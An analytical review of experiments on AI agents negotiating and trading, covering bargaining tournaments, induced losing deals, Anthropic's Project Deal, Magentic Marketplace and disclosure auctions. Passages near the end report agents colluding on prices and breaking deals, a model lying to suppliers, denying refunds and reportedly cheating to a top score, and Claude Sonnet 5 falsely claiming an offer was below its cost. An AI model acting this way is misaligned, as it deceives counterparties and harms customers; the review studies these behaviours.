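|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 30.1 | 67.9% |
| TrackerAgent | (program) | 28.7 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Google | 28.0 | 50.0% |
| SetRaceAgent | (program) | 27.3 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 26.4 | 1 of 4 games |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | DeepSeek | 23.9 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | OpenAI | 22.6 | 14.3% |
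| EconomyAgent | (program) | 22.1 | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 21.8 | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Google | 20.5 | 0.0% |

The ratings have margins of error of roughly three to five points, so they can distinguish the top models from the bottom ones but not models ranked next to each other. Four equal players would each win 25% of games, and only the two newer Gemini models clearly beat that against the programs. Google's models came both first and last, so here too the developer was a poor predictor of how well a model did.

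The weakest models made mistakes that a few lines of code can prevent. In 1.2% of auctions, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite bid more money than it had, which the programs never did. It also once challenged an opponent for a goose when it had no money. DeepSeek v3.2 raised its own bid from 10 to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody else was bidding. Müller and Müller list such raises among the failures of language models, but TrackerAgent and SetRaceAgent also made most of their bids this way, so the habit alone does not explain losing.

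Müller and Müller find that higher-ranked models spent more efficiently. Gemini 3 Flash earned 1.77 points per coin, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite earned 0.23. This comparison is partly circular because the measure includes the final score, so winners will tend to do well on it. The timing of bids is more informative. Gemini 3 Flash bid about a quarter of a set's value early and two and a half times its value late, when a single card could complete a set. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite bid about twice the value throughout and ran out of money. All seven models were inexpensive and set to reason little, so flagship models might avoid many of these errors.

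### Do the haggling rankings carry over?

The models' rankings in price bargaining carry over only in part to deals with several issues. Zhu and colleagues offer the best test because they had the same thirteen models negotiate both. GPT-5 was clearly first on price, but several models were statistically tied for first in the multi-issue deals. Claude Opus 4.5 was in that leading group, although it had taken a smaller share than GPT-4.1 when bargaining over price. ERNIE 4.5 did badly in both, but additional software raised it from twelfth to seventh place in the multi-issue deals.

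GPT-5 also kept a smaller share of the surplus against business students when several terms were at stake, with 46.2% in a job negotiation compared with 60.3% when they bargained only over price. The two results are not fully comparable, because the students had just received coaching for the job negotiation. Their lead in it was also not statistically significant.

These rankings also measure only each side's share of the gain, but a principal can earn more from a smaller share if the deal produces a larger total gain.

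## When does a stronger model lead a weaker one into a losing deal?

A principal who gets a small share of a profitable deal is still better off than with no deal, while a losing deal leaves the principal worse off. People may call either outcome exploitation when the other side has the stronger model, even if the weaker model would have lost money against anyone. These cases require different evidence and different remedies.

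### Three meanings of exploitation

Suppose a seller will accept no less than $60 and a buyer will pay no more than $100. If they agree on $65, the buyer gains $35 and the seller gains only $5, but both are better off than with no deal. In nearly all the unequal deals in the tournaments, both sides likewise gain something.

A buyer that persuades the seller to drop its price to $55 has caused the seller's loss. To show that a buyer caused such losses, researchers need to have the same seller bargain over the same items with several buyers and find that it accepts losing deals more often from one of them.

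A seller that miscalculates its cost and asks for $55 has made an unforced error, because the buyer profits from the mistake but did nothing to cause it. The evidence for an unforced error is either a loss rate that stays about the same across opponents or a record showing that the losing side proposed the price itself.

### Losing deals when no good price exists

In the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, all 25 pairings faced the same 200 cases in which no deal could benefit both sides. Comparing pairings can therefore separate losses induced by the opponent from a model's own mistakes. In one example, the buyer offers $800 for a used laptop it values at $850, while the seller needs at least $1,100. Accepting would cost the seller $300 and gain the buyer $50.

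Sellers accepted losing deals in 5.0% of these cases when o3 was the buyer, and in at most 0.4% with any other buyer.

| Seller | Losing deals with o3 buying (200 cases) | Losing deals with the other four buyers (800 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23 (11.5%) | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 (9.5%) | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 (3.5%) | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1 (0.5%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| o3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 and the two Gemini models sold at a loss only to o3, although they bargained over the same items with four other buyers, including their own copies. This is good evidence that o3 induced the losses. As a buyer, o3 exceeded its own limit only once in 1,000 no-gains cases, so it almost always gained from these deals. DeepSeek's few losses look more like its own mistakes, since four of the six came in sales to its own copy.

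In no-gains cases, sellers accepted 55 losing deals and buyers accepted eight. o3 was the buyer in 50 of the sellers' losses, while the other four buyers induced only five in 4,000 cases. Bergemann and colleagues conclude from the gap between sellers and buyers that models have a systematic difficulty with selling in no-gains cases, but the weakness appears mainly against o3. As a seller, o3 also induced six of the buyers' eight losses, though these are too few to conclude much from.

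The paper also explains the pattern by strength, saying that o3 presses weaker sellers into bad deals while stronger ones resist. Two results do not fit this explanation. DeepSeek kept the smallest share of the surplus as a seller, yet it almost never sold to o3 at a loss, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did so seven times. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also nearly as successful a buyer as o3, but no seller sold to it at a loss. Strength alone evidently does not determine which models push others into losing deals or which models accept them.

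Extreme opening offers cannot explain o3's effect either, although Bergemann and colleagues point to its aggressive anchoring. o3's opening offers were unusual only when it was selling. As a buyer, it opened much like Gemini 2.5 Pro. o3's messages to the sellers may explain the difference, but measures based on offers cannot detect this. Some sellers may also have accepted a low price because o3 added a bonus, which the scoring ignores.

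When a profitable deal was possible, sellers accepted a losing price from o3 in only 0.2% of negotiations, about as rarely as from other buyers. A likely reason is that o3 raises its bids until the deal closes. If there are prices that both sides can profitably accept, its bids soon reach them. Otherwise, the bids stop below the seller's minimum, and the seller has to choose between a loss and no deal. A weaker model's failure to walk away therefore seems more dangerous than a low price itself.

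### Losses without a stronger opponent

Most of the losing deals that Liang and Xu found came from self-play, where neither side is the stronger model. One side lost money in 6.5% of the 2,136 self-play deals. The rate was 19.2% for the baseline models, 0.6% for the mid-tier models and zero for the flagships.

Two of the three baseline models accounted for nearly all the losses in that group. Losing deals made up 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's agreements and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's. Neither is a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. The third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can reason this way and had a rate of 2.9%. But the two models without reasoning are also the oldest in the study, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general progress.

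In one negotiation, a buyer with low demand proposed to pay $2,400 for 40 units and wrote that this left a small profit margin. It would only have broken even if it had sold every unit at the retail price of $60. Because demand was uncertain, its expected revenue was $2,160.63, for an expected loss of $239.37. In another negotiation, a seller offered 45 units for $900 and told the buyer that the price covered its costs, which were $1,350. In both cases the losing side proposed the terms itself, so the other side did not force the error.

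Buyers lost money in 5.1% of deals and sellers in 1.4%, perhaps because a seller only has to multiply the quantity by $30, while a buyer has to estimate how many units it will sell. Liang and Xu attribute 109 of the 138 losing deals to miscalculated revenue and 29 to miscalculated cost. Buyers lost in 109 deals and sellers in 29, so Liang and Xu seem to have inferred the cause from who lost rather than diagnosed it independently. They acknowledge that an agent might calculate correctly and then fail to apply the rule against losing deals.

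Liang and Xu never paired GPT-4o-mini or Qwen2.5-14B with a stronger model, so these results do not show what a stronger opponent would have done. A flagship model might have caused more losses, or it might only have profited from the same errors.

A result from Bergemann and colleagues suggests that a weak model can accept losing deals at the same rate against different opponents. They tested Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B as a seller against two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, with 400 cases for each in which no deal could benefit both sides. Before any additional training, Qwen3-8B accepted losing deals in 4.0% of cases against each model, although o3-mini was the harder bargainer. The larger Qwen3-14B accepted almost none from either.

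### Shopping with a fixed budget

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind PieArena, studied a wider range of costly mistakes in consumer purchases. They collected 100 real products, including electronics, motor vehicles and real estate, and used 50 in the main experiment. Both agents received the retail price, but only the seller received the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer received its budget.

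The researchers gave the buyer five different budgets for each product. For a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596, the budgets would be:

| Budget level | Amount | Prices within both limits |
|---|---|---|
| 120% of retail | $32,394 | $21,596 to $32,394 |
| Retail | $26,995 | $21,596 to $26,995 |
| Midway between retail and cost | $24,296 | $21,596 to $24,296 |
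| Cost | $21,596 | $21,596 only |
| 80% of cost | $17,277 | None |

Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba each played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The buyer opened, and the negotiation could run for up to 30 rounds. GPT-4o read the conversation after each round, extracted the seller's latest price and judged whether the buyer had accepted it.

OpenAI's o3 got the largest discounts as a buyer and gave the smallest as a seller, while GPT-3.5 was the weakest overall. But o3 closed fewer deals than average at every budget level, unlike in the tournament, where it closed the most. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made the highest total profits as sellers, at 13.3 and 12 times GPT-3.5's total, while most models made about 9.6 times as much as GPT-3.5. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit margin but closed too few deals to benefit from it, while GPT-3.5 and the Qwen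 models closed many deals at thin margins. The profit totals are dollar sums across phones, cars and houses, so the most expensive properties largely determine them.

When one side was GPT-3.5, the weakest model, the choice of seller mattered more than the choice of buyer. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was buying, but by only 2.6 points across buyers when it was selling. However, a seller that gives everyone large discounts leaves little room for buyers to differ. In the tournament, changing the buyer mattered nearly as much as changing the seller.

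### Broken limits, overpayment and stalled talks

The next table shows how often each model broke its limit, as a percentage of all its negotiations in that role.

| Model | Paid more than its budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
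| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

Buyers went over budget only at the three budget levels below the retail price, so Qwen2.5-7B must have overspent in about a fifth of its negotiations at those levels. Sellers also sold below cost most often when the buyer could not afford the item. Even o4-mini occasionally did so then, though it never did at other budget levels. This fits the tournament result that losing deals are most likely when no good price exists. But Zhu and colleagues report the budget breaches by model and budget, not by opponent, so we cannot tell from their data whether stronger models induced them.

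The small percentages may partly reflect errors in reading the conversations. If a buyer agreed to a lower price than the seller had just named, the record could show the seller's price instead. In the tournament, where agents made and accepted offers through separate commands, o3 broke its limit as a buyer in at most 0.1% of negotiations.

GPT-4o-mini kept to its budget better than any other model in the shopping experiment, but it was the least reliable model in Liang and Xu's contract experiment, where most of its losses came when it was buying. The difference may partly be because it closed few deals as a shopper. Also, a shopper only has to compare a price with a stated budget, while the retailer in the contract experiment has to work out its own limit from uncertain demand.

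Some buyers stayed within a large budget but paid more than the retail price. This happened with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models, but not with the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 or o4-mini. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked for the budget early on, the buyer revealed it, and the seller then raised the price towards it. If the buyer could have bought the product elsewhere at retail, the overpayment was an induced loss. Zhu and colleagues say they told buyers not to reveal their budgets unless necessary. That instruction appears in the prompt excerpt in the main text but not in the fuller prompt in the appendix, so buyers who revealed their budgets may not have been disobeying it.

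Buyers also bargained less hard when they had more to spend. The average discount differed by nearly nine percentage points between the budget levels with the largest and smallest discounts. Part of that gap arises because some budgets are too small to buy the car without a discount. A buyer who can spend only $24,296 on the Camry needs at least 10% off to complete a valid purchase, while one with $32,394 does not. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much a larger budget weakens a buyer's effort.

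In other negotiations, weaker buyers with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one, until they reached the 30-round limit without a deal. This wastes time and computation, but the buyer does not lose money on a bad purchase.

### What does a weaker agent cost its principal?

To measure the cost of using a weaker agent, Zhu and colleagues compared 39 deals that each of seven pairings had completed. The baseline was DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. When GPT-3.5 or one of the Qwen models replaced it as the buyer, the average price rose by 1.1% to about 2%. When one of these models replaced it as the seller, the average price fell by 6.9% to 14.1%, with the largest drop for GPT-3.5.

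These price changes measure hard bargains, not sales below cost. The paper describes the largest change as the seller earning 14.13% less, but this refers to revenue, and the effect on profit can be much greater. When DeepSeek-R1 was the buyer, DeepSeek-R1 as the seller gave an average discount of 6.1%, and GPT-3.5 gave 17.4%. Applied to the Camry, these discounts would keep both sellers above cost, but the stronger one would make a profit of about $3,750 and the weaker one about $715, or 81% less.

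The exact percentages deserve little weight. The average price was about $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties could dominate the comparison. The direction of the effect is more secure, because in a separate experiment with six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger models got better prices in both roles, against one another and against DeepSeek-R1.

### Have newer models stopped making losing deals?

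Models have become much less likely to make losing deals when bargaining with their own copies. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max made none in 720 self-play negotiations, and neither did the mid-tier GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Earlier models also improved in no-gains cases. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, tested by Deng and colleagues in 2024, reached a deal in about 5% of no-gains conversations with its own copy. Rates published by Bergemann and colleagues imply that DeepSeek-V3-0324 did so in 2% of self-play cases and each of the other four models in at most 0.5%, though their prompt contained much more guidance.

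There is less evidence that newer models resist pressure better, because a profitable deal was always possible in Liang and Xu's contracts. o3 led other models into losses almost only when no profitable deal existed (no-gains cases). When a profitable deal did exist, the models in the tournament also accepted losing prices in less than 1% of negotiations, so a model that avoids losses in such cases may still accept them in no-gains cases. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss to o3 in 11.5% of no-gains cases but never to its own copy, so self-play can miss the problem. A fair test of the newest models would include many no-gains cases and strong opponents from other developers.

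Losing deals also occurred when the flagships negotiated with one another. Qwen3-Max made three losing sales, or about two in every thousand negotiations. That rate would matter to a firm that automates thousands of small contracts.

### Would an automatic check prevent these losses?

Liang and Xu recommend that software verify both sides' profits when firms use weaker models. They did not test such a check, but in a simple sale, ordinary software could compare the price with the principal's limit before an agent accepts it, and block the acceptance if it would cause a loss. In the tournament's no-gains cases, this would have stopped every losing deal without blocking a good one.

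Writing the same rule into the prompt is not enough. Bergemann and colleagues ordered every agent to calculate its gain before acting, and Zhu and colleagues repeatedly told buyers not to exceed their budgets, but some models broke these rules. Liang and Xu consider instructions sufficient for mid-tier and flagship models, but their experiments did not include the no-gains cases in which models stronger than GPT-4o-mini failed. Comparing two numbers also takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to rely on instructions alone.

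The check has to cover the offers an agent makes as well as those it accepts. In both of Liang and Xu's examples, the losing side proposed the bad terms, so a check only on what it accepted would have missed them. A marketplace that knew both sides' limits could inspect the final contract, but a firm usually knows only its own limits and must check each offer before sending it.

Such a check also depends on having the right limit. A seller may know its production cost, but a retailer has to forecast demand, and a wrong forecast can make a losing contract look profitable. Someone must also put a money value on bonuses, warranties and delivery dates before software can include them. A budget limit would not have stopped buyers from paying more than the retail price, because they could afford it. They would also have needed a limit based on the product's price elsewhere.

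Even a perfect limit does not protect a principal from a poor deal. With a minimum of $60, the software would block a sale at $59 but allow one at $61, even if the buyer would have paid $100.

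## What happens when many agents trade in one market?

A market gives a weak bargainer some protection, because agents can choose a partner, make bidders compete or leave for someone else. If a seller needs at least $60 and a buyer would pay up to $100, a limit on what the seller may accept cannot prevent a sale at $61, but a second buyer who offers $70 could. But this protection works only if agents use their alternatives, and in some experiments they hardly did.

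### How rivals narrow the bargaining range

Suppose again that a buyer will pay up to $100 and a seller needs at least $60. If another seller offers the same item and needs at least $70, the buyer has no reason to pay the first seller more than $70, because the rival could undercut any higher price and still profit. The range of possible prices shrinks from $40 to $10, and the buyer keeps at least 75% of the surplus even if it bargains badly. Rival buyers help a seller in the same way. With one seller and a second buyer who would pay up to $95, the price should be between $95 and $100.

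The two-sided experiments left this out, because the researchers chose each agent's partner and an agent that walked away earned nothing.

A market can also lose value by matching the wrong buyers and sellers, which cannot happen with only one buyer and one seller. Suppose two buyers would pay up to $100 and $65, and two sellers need at least $60 and $90. The best outcome is a single deal between the $100 buyer and the $60 seller, which creates a gain of $40. If the $100 buyer instead trades with the $90 seller, and the $65 buyer with the $60 seller, both deals are profitable, but the total gain is only $15. The number of deals is therefore an even worse measure of a market's performance than the deal rate is of a pair's.

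The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically. If an agent can ask ten sellers almost as easily as one, competition could protect buyers better than it does when people do the asking.

### A week of trading by Claude agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes a December 2025 market in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each person's answers went into their agent's prompt. Everyone had $100 to spend, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for purchases and sales.

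The agents traded in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software gave them turns in random order, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language with no set protocol, and nobody could step in or approve a deal.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People handed over the goods in only one of the all-Opus markets. Agents in that market closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, with more than 500 items on offer.

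Models were assigned at random, so Anthropic could compare the same person's results and the same items' prices under both models. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model made no difference. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
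| Deals per participant | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price effects are large for such cheap goods, which sold for a median of $12 and an average of about $20. They are also imprecise. Based on the p-value, the true effect for sellers could plausibly be anywhere from about $0.30 to $5. Anthropic adds that the agents' deals were not a random sample, so the estimates may overstate how much better Opus bargained if it also found better opportunities. The result was similar for the 44 items that sold once through Opus and once through Haiku in the two mixed markets. Opus got $3.64 more for them on average.

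The same buyer bought the same broken folding bike for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and for $65 when Opus did. Rival bids can push a price above what the seller asked, which rarely happens when there is only one buyer. Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and came down to $35. Opus asked $60 for it, several agents wanted it, and the price rose to $65.

The two price effects almost cancel. Switching the seller from Haiku to Opus raises the price by $2.68, and switching the buyer lowers it by $2.45, so switching both raises it by only 23 cents. A better agent therefore helps its principal only as long as the other side has a worse one. In the published averages, Opus sellers got $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55. The same estimates suggest that the buyer's model accounts for about $2.45 of that gap. The rest may well come from differences in what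 the two groups of buyers bought, rather than from bargaining.

The effect on the number of deals may matter more than the effect on prices. The four markets had 782 deals, and the average participant took part in 5.7 per market, so a difference of two is large. Part of that difference may come from Opus agents reaching good partners before Haiku agents did. The real market, where everyone had Opus, had 186 deals, while the other three averaged 199, so there is no sign that stronger agents increase total trade.

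Both models in Project Deal come from Anthropic, so it shows only the effect of a capability gap, not how Claude would have done against a model from OpenAI or Google.

### Did people notice that they had the weaker agent?

Participants saw their results from all four markets and answered a survey before learning which market was real or how the markets differed. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Participants also ranked their four bundles of purchases and sales, one from each market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 ranked the Haiku bundle higher.

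The survey is too small to firmly establish Anthropic's conclusion that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. An average near 4 on the fairness scale could also result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. And people ranked whole bundles, so getting an item they liked could easily outweigh a few dollars' difference in price.

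Even so, these participants were better placed to notice than most people who use agents would be, because they could see what happened to the same belongings in four markets. Someone who sends out a single agent would learn that the bike sold for $38 but not that it could have sold for $65.

Participants seemed content with agents that knew little about them. One participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the participant already owned. Still, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, so the public might be less satisfied.

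### Did the model matter more than the instructions?

Some participants in Project Deal wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others told theirs to start with lowball offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items were not detectably more likely to sell. The items that did sell brought in about $6 more, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

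Anthropic says that model quality mattered much more than aggressive instructions. The comparison is uneven, though, because models were assigned at random while people chose their own instructions, and people who want a hard bargainer may differ in other ways. The estimate for buyers is also so imprecise that aggressive instructions could have saved them about $3 per item, more than Opus did. Anthropic did not detect an effect of aggressive instructions, but this does not show that they have none.

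Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel, gives better evidence. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they like to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and swapped on an open trading floor. Afterwards, the researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. The model again affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, and this time the researchers had varied both themselves. How far this result generalizes depends on which models and instructions they compared, since two similar models could differ less than two extreme prompts.

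Anthropic says the agents traded well and attributes the market's shortfall mostly to what they didn't know about their principals. Each participant ranked ten books, and the agent's own ranking agreed with its principal's on 61% of the possible pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good after a five-minute chat. But for a typical pair, an agent that swapped one book for the other because it ranked it higher would get the one its principal liked less about 39% of the time.

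### Why can more sellers leave buyers worse off?

Project Deal's agents could see all of their few dozen possible partners in one channel. In a larger market, an agent has to search for partners and decide which ones to contact. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Microsoft researchers, introduces an open-source market for studying this. Assistant agents represent customers, and service agents represent restaurants or building contractors. An assistant agent can search for businesses, send messages and pay, while a service agent can reply and send a proposal with items and prices. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

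A purchase counts only if it meets the whole request. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. The researchers value a met request at twice the average price, or $22. The customer gains $12 by buying the dish for $10 at a restaurant with music, but loses the full $9 by buying it for $9 at one without. The best possible result is to buy from the cheapest business that meets the whole request, so the test mainly measures how well agents choose a partner and only slightly how well they haggle.

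The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 from Anthropic, and several smaller open models. Bansal and colleagues report the customers' gains separately for each model, so their results compare markets that run on different models but don't show which model does better when they trade with each other.

With ordinary text search, the proprietary models did better than picking at random among businesses with the right items, and better than picking the cheapest of those businesses without checking the amenities. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result, so finding suitable sellers was a larger obstacle for them than talking to those sellers.

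When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may be capable of better results. A rational shopper would not lose from a longer list, since it could ignore everything after the third entry.

Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, no matter how many were available. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses did not lead to better results.

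One reason may be every model's severe bias towards the first proposal to arrive, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a good offer. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the two problems compound each other, because an assistant with a long list starts more conversations with unsuitable businesses. Its earliest proposals are then more likely to be poor, and it tends to accept an early one.

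This bias removes much of the protection that competing sellers should give buyers. In the earlier example, a seller who needs $70 keeps the price down only if the buyer waits for that seller's proposal. An assistant that accepts the first tolerable proposal is negotiating only with whoever answered fastest, so businesses gain more from fast software than from low prices. A marketplace could counter this by holding proposals until several have arrived, then delivering them together.

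### When rival sellers talk to each other

Competition also fails to protect buyers if the sellers agree not to compete. Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model manages stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of which are adversarial, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines, so models from different developers meet as rival sellers rather than as buyer and seller.

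Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a contest between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The three could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

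A price agreement among agents is fragile when each can profit by breaking it. If three agents selling drinks agree to charge at least $3 for a can that costs them $1, one that charges $2.90 earns ten cents less per can but may take most of the others' customers. Its rivals then have to lower their prices too, and buyers pay less. But the agreement may still hold, so buyers can't count on a lower price.

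Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That balance reflects a year of decisions about stock, suppliers and prices, so it is a poor measure of bargaining skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had won an earlier round. According to Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-5.5 had won with clean tactics while Claude Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied customers refunds. Altman has an obvious interest in that description. But the lead passed from one developer to another within a generation of models, which fits the pattern in two-sided bargaining, where the developer also did not reliably predict who would win.

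Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* describes misconduct as more pronounced in the Arena than when a model runs its business alone. The models knew they were in a simulation, so they might have behaved differently with real customers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion, sabotage and failures of coordination among groups of Claude agents, so collusion doesn't require models from different developers.

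### Would it help if traders knew each other's limits?

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested auctions with ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In most cases, the auctions worked less well when every agent knew what the item was worth to all the others, even though hidden limits cause many failed deals in two-sided bargaining.

The market is a double auction with three buyers and three sellers, each trading at most one unit. All six submit a price at the same time and cannot revise it. The auction matches the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of the two prices if the bid is at least as high as the ask, and trading stops at the first pair whose bid is below the ask. Buyers may not bid above their limit, and sellers may not ask less than their cost.

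The researchers ran the same 30 markets at three levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, each agent knew only its own limit. At the middle level, it also knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. At the highest level, it knew everyone's exact figures. The table shows what share of the possible gain five of the models each realized at the middle and highest levels when copies of one model filled all six places.

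| Model | Rankings only | Exact limits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% | −7.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% | −35.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% | −19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% | −30.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% | −1.6 |

Nine of the ten models realized less with exact limits, and only Gemini 3.7 Flash realized more. The often-quoted fall for Claude Opus 5.5, from 94.6% to 64.1%, does not measure the effect of moving from secrecy to openness, because the traders behind the 94.6% figure already knew the rankings.

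The auction still matched the right buyers and sellers. If every profitable pair it matched had traded, the agents would have realized over 99% of the possible gain at both levels. They lost gains because they held out for prices too far in their own favor. For example, a buyer with a limit of $100 and a seller with a cost of $60 might bid $85 and ask $75 if they know only the rankings, and trade at $80. If the seller knows that the buyer can pay $100, it may ask $90, and if the buyer knows the seller's cost, it may bid $70. They then fail to trade and lose a $40 gain. With exact limits, sellers of every model asked for more above their costs, and buyers of every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values.

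This failure differs from those that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved unavoidable, which come from hidden values. Here the traders were fully informed and could in principle realize the whole gain. If the buyer and the seller in the example both name $80, neither can do better by naming another price. But the same is true if both name $65 or both name $95, and agents that choose simultaneously have no way to settle on one price. This mattered more when there was more to divide. Nine models completed fewer trades when even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a wide margin, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed the same number.

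Each side can still gain from learning the other's limits, even where both would be better off if neither knew. In a smaller test with four models, the sellers' share of the gains fell when only the buyers knew the exact limits and rose when only the sellers did. When both sides knew them, the total gains fell for the GPT models and Grok but rose for Gemini.

Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions between models from different developers, which are the most relevant to a market where firms choose their own agents. They tested all six pairings of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3. In each pairing, one model played all the buyers and the other all the sellers, and then they switched roles. Disclosing exact limits lowered the realized gain for every pair by 4.9 to 14.6 points, including the three pairs with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had benefited from disclosure when it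 traded with its own copies. The published figures average over both role assignments, so they show how much each pair lost together but not which model did better.

The exact percentages could shift if the experiment were repeated. The margins of error reflect differences between the 30 markets but not how a model's behavior varies when it faces the same market twice. All the models ran at low reasoning effort.

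### When agents can answer each other

Disclosure did less harm when agents could reply. The same study had copies of each model haggle over one item, with a limit of two, four or six messages. To measure how evenly they split the surplus, Erdogan and colleagues used

score = 4 × (buyer's gain) × (seller's gain) / surplus².

An equal split scores 1 and a failed negotiation scores 0. Seven of the ten models scored higher with six messages when they knew the exact limits than when they knew only that a profitable price existed.

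With two messages, one side makes an offer and the other can only accept or refuse. When the limits are exact, the first side can take nearly all of the surplus. GPT-5.1 kept 97.3% of the surplus when it opened as the seller and 0.4% when it was the seller responding to an offer. With six messages, the first share fell to 74.5% and the second rose to 32.6%. Grok 4.7's shares changed much less, and it still got 98.7% when it opened as the seller. With exact limits, its agents reached agreement every time, up from 80%. But their average score per deal fell from 0.89 to 0.17, about what a 96 to 4 split would give.

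Replies don't fully solve the problem, partly because agents can use them to bluff. In one negotiation where each side knew only its own limit, Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that had cost it $22.40, and GPT-5.1 could pay up to $26.60. GPT-5.1 offered $25. Claude noted in its private reasoning that it would make $2.60 at that price, but told GPT-5.1 that the offer was below its cost. It gave the same reason for rejecting a final offer of $26, and both earned nothing. In a market, GPT-5.1 could have offered $26 to another seller.

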